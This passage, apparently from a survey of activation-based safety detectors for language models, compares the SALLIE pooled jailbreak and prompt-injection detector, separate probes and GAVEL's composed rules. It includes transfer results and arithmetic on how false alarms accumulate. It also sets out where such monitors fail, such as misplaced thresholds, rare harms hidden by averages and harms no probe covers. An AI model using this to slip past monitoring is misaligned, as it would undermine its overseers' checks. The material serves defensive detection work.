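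Earlier researchers mostly avoided single neurons because one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. But a neuron whose contribution is easy to interpret can still be an imprecise detector. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels, so a hacking detector based on it would also flag questions about the Bible.

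### A shared class for jailbreaks and prompt injections

A pooled detector treats several problems as one class from the start. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) does this for jailbreaks and prompt injections, in both text and images. Its training data has about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, and the labels don't distinguish between the two kinds of attack.

At each layer, SALLIE compares the last token's activation with stored activations from the training data, finds the k most similar, and computes the share that came from malicious inputs. It then averages these shares over a range of layers. For example, if k is 5 and three layers have 4, 5 and 3 malicious matches, the score is (0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8, so a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the input.

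The researchers tested how much of this set-up can be reused on another model. In one version, they kept k, the relative range of layers, the method of compressing the activations and the threshold. In another, they kept everything except the threshold, and in a third they chose all the settings again for each model. Every version needs a new store of activations, because different models represent the same text with different numbers. The researchers had not used Gemma-4-E2B to choose the shared settings, so it is a useful test:

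| Input to Gemma-4-E2B | F1, all settings reused | F1, new threshold only |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Images | 0.68 | 0.98 |

So most of the loss on images came from a badly placed threshold. Reuse failed on SmolVLM2 because no shared settings met the researchers' limit of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless validation examples. A threshold that meets this limit on validation examples can still produce too many false alarms on new data. When all settings were chosen for Phi-3.5, the false-alarm rate on new text was 0.5%, five times the limit.

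These results concern transfer between models. They concern transfer between text and images only in the sense that both use the same stored examples. They don't show that a detector trained on jailbreaks would catch injections, because the training data always included both. SALLIE uses one threshold for both kinds of attack, so an operator can't make it stricter about injections alone.

### Comparing the designs

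| | One pooled label | Separate probes | Composed elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | SALLIE | LLMScan | GAVEL |
| Information in a flag | Something unwanted is present | Which property is present | Which rule fired, and on which elements |
| Thresholds | One for all the properties | One for each property | One for each element |
| Adding a property | Retrain on labelled examples of it | Train one more probe | Write a rule, and retrain the shared network if an element is missing |
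| Typical weakness | Good average results can hide poor detection of a rare property | False alarms add up | Harmless conversations can contain all the elements of a rule |

A pooled label is simplest when every flag leads to the same action. TACIT, the pooled detector for AI agents, did well on collections represented in its training data but no better than guessing on one that was left out. A pooled detector therefore still needs examples of each risk.

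Combining elements suits contextual leakage in principle, because the same information can be acceptable for one recipient and wrong for another. An operator could combine an element for a diagnosis with one for a conversation with an employer. NeuroFilter does part of this by taking a weighted sum of probes for forbidden topics, but it doesn't detect the recipient. For memorised leakage, a rule could require both personal information and a sign of successful recall, such as PrivacyXray's score. If both detectors worked, the rule would ignore a correct capital city, which isn't personal, and an invented phone number, which isn't recalled. GAVEL's published rules cover neither case, because they treat personal information as a topic and don't test whether it is true or who may receive it.

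### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a company runs ten separate probes, each of which flags 1% of harmless conversations. If their errors are independent, the chance that none of them flags a given harmless conversation is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. At least one probe therefore flags 9.6% of harmless conversations. Different overlaps give these results for 100,000 harmless conversations:

| Overlap between the probes' false alarms | Conversations with at least one flag | Share |
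|---|---|---|
| All ten probes flag the same conversations | 1,000 | 1% |
| Half of each probe's false alarms fall on the same 500 conversations, and the rest are independent | About 5,400 | 5.4% |
| All false alarms are independent | About 9,600 | 9.6% |
| No two probes flag the same conversation | 10,000 | 10% |

The probes raise 10,000 flags in every row. When the flags overlap, they affect fewer conversations, but they may also fall more often on the same people, such as security researchers or doctors. If the probes' errors are independent, keeping the combined false-positive rate at 1% would require the company to lower each probe's rate to about 0.1%, which usually means missing more harmful cases.

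False positives from separate rules may have accumulated in GAVEL's result on UltraChat. If the 8.8% counts conversations flagged by any of the nine rules, and the rules made independent errors at equal rates, each rule would have a false-positive rate of about 1%.

Requiring several elements at once has the opposite effect. If personal information, payment tools and each of the seven instructions appeared independently in 10% of ordinary conversations, at least one instruction would appear in 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. The shop-scam rule would then fire on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.52, or about 0.5% of conversations. In a real shop's support service, the three conditions might hold in 80%, 90% and 95% of conversations, and the rule would fire on about 68% if they were again independent. The element detector would be correct in these cases because the elements would be present, so a company would need to test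 each rule on its own harmless traffic.

### The case for narrow detectors

Training a separate probe for each property keeps the meaning of its labels clear. A label for memorised leakage can show whether an answer matches a real record, while a toxicity label is usually a text classifier's score. If a pooled training set contains 9,500 toxic replies and 500 leaks, a detector that finds every toxic reply and no leaks catches 95% of the positive cases. Separate test results for each property would reveal that it misses the leaks.

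Narrow detectors also allow different thresholds for different harms. A bank might accept a 1% false-positive rate for possible leaks of account numbers, since a second check takes little time, but only 0.1% for toxic language. A pooled detector gives a single score, so the bank can't set both rates unless it adds another classifier to tell the two problems apart.

Separate probes are also easier to update. Adding one leaves the scores of the others unchanged, as Goodfire noted for its system at Rakuten. Retraining a pooled classifier can change its scores for every property, so the company has to test them all again. GAVEL is in between, because changing a rule doesn't require retraining the network but adding an element does. Changing the underlying model creates work for all of these designs, because it alters the activations that every detector uses.

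Separate probes still need to be tested together, since a new one can raise the total number of false alarms even if it works well alone. They can also miss harms that none of them covers. For example, a probe for toxic language and another for leaked phone numbers may both miss a polite message that reveals where someone is hiding from a violent partner. A company could catch some of these cases by also running a pooled detector, with a strict threshold so that it adds few false alarms.
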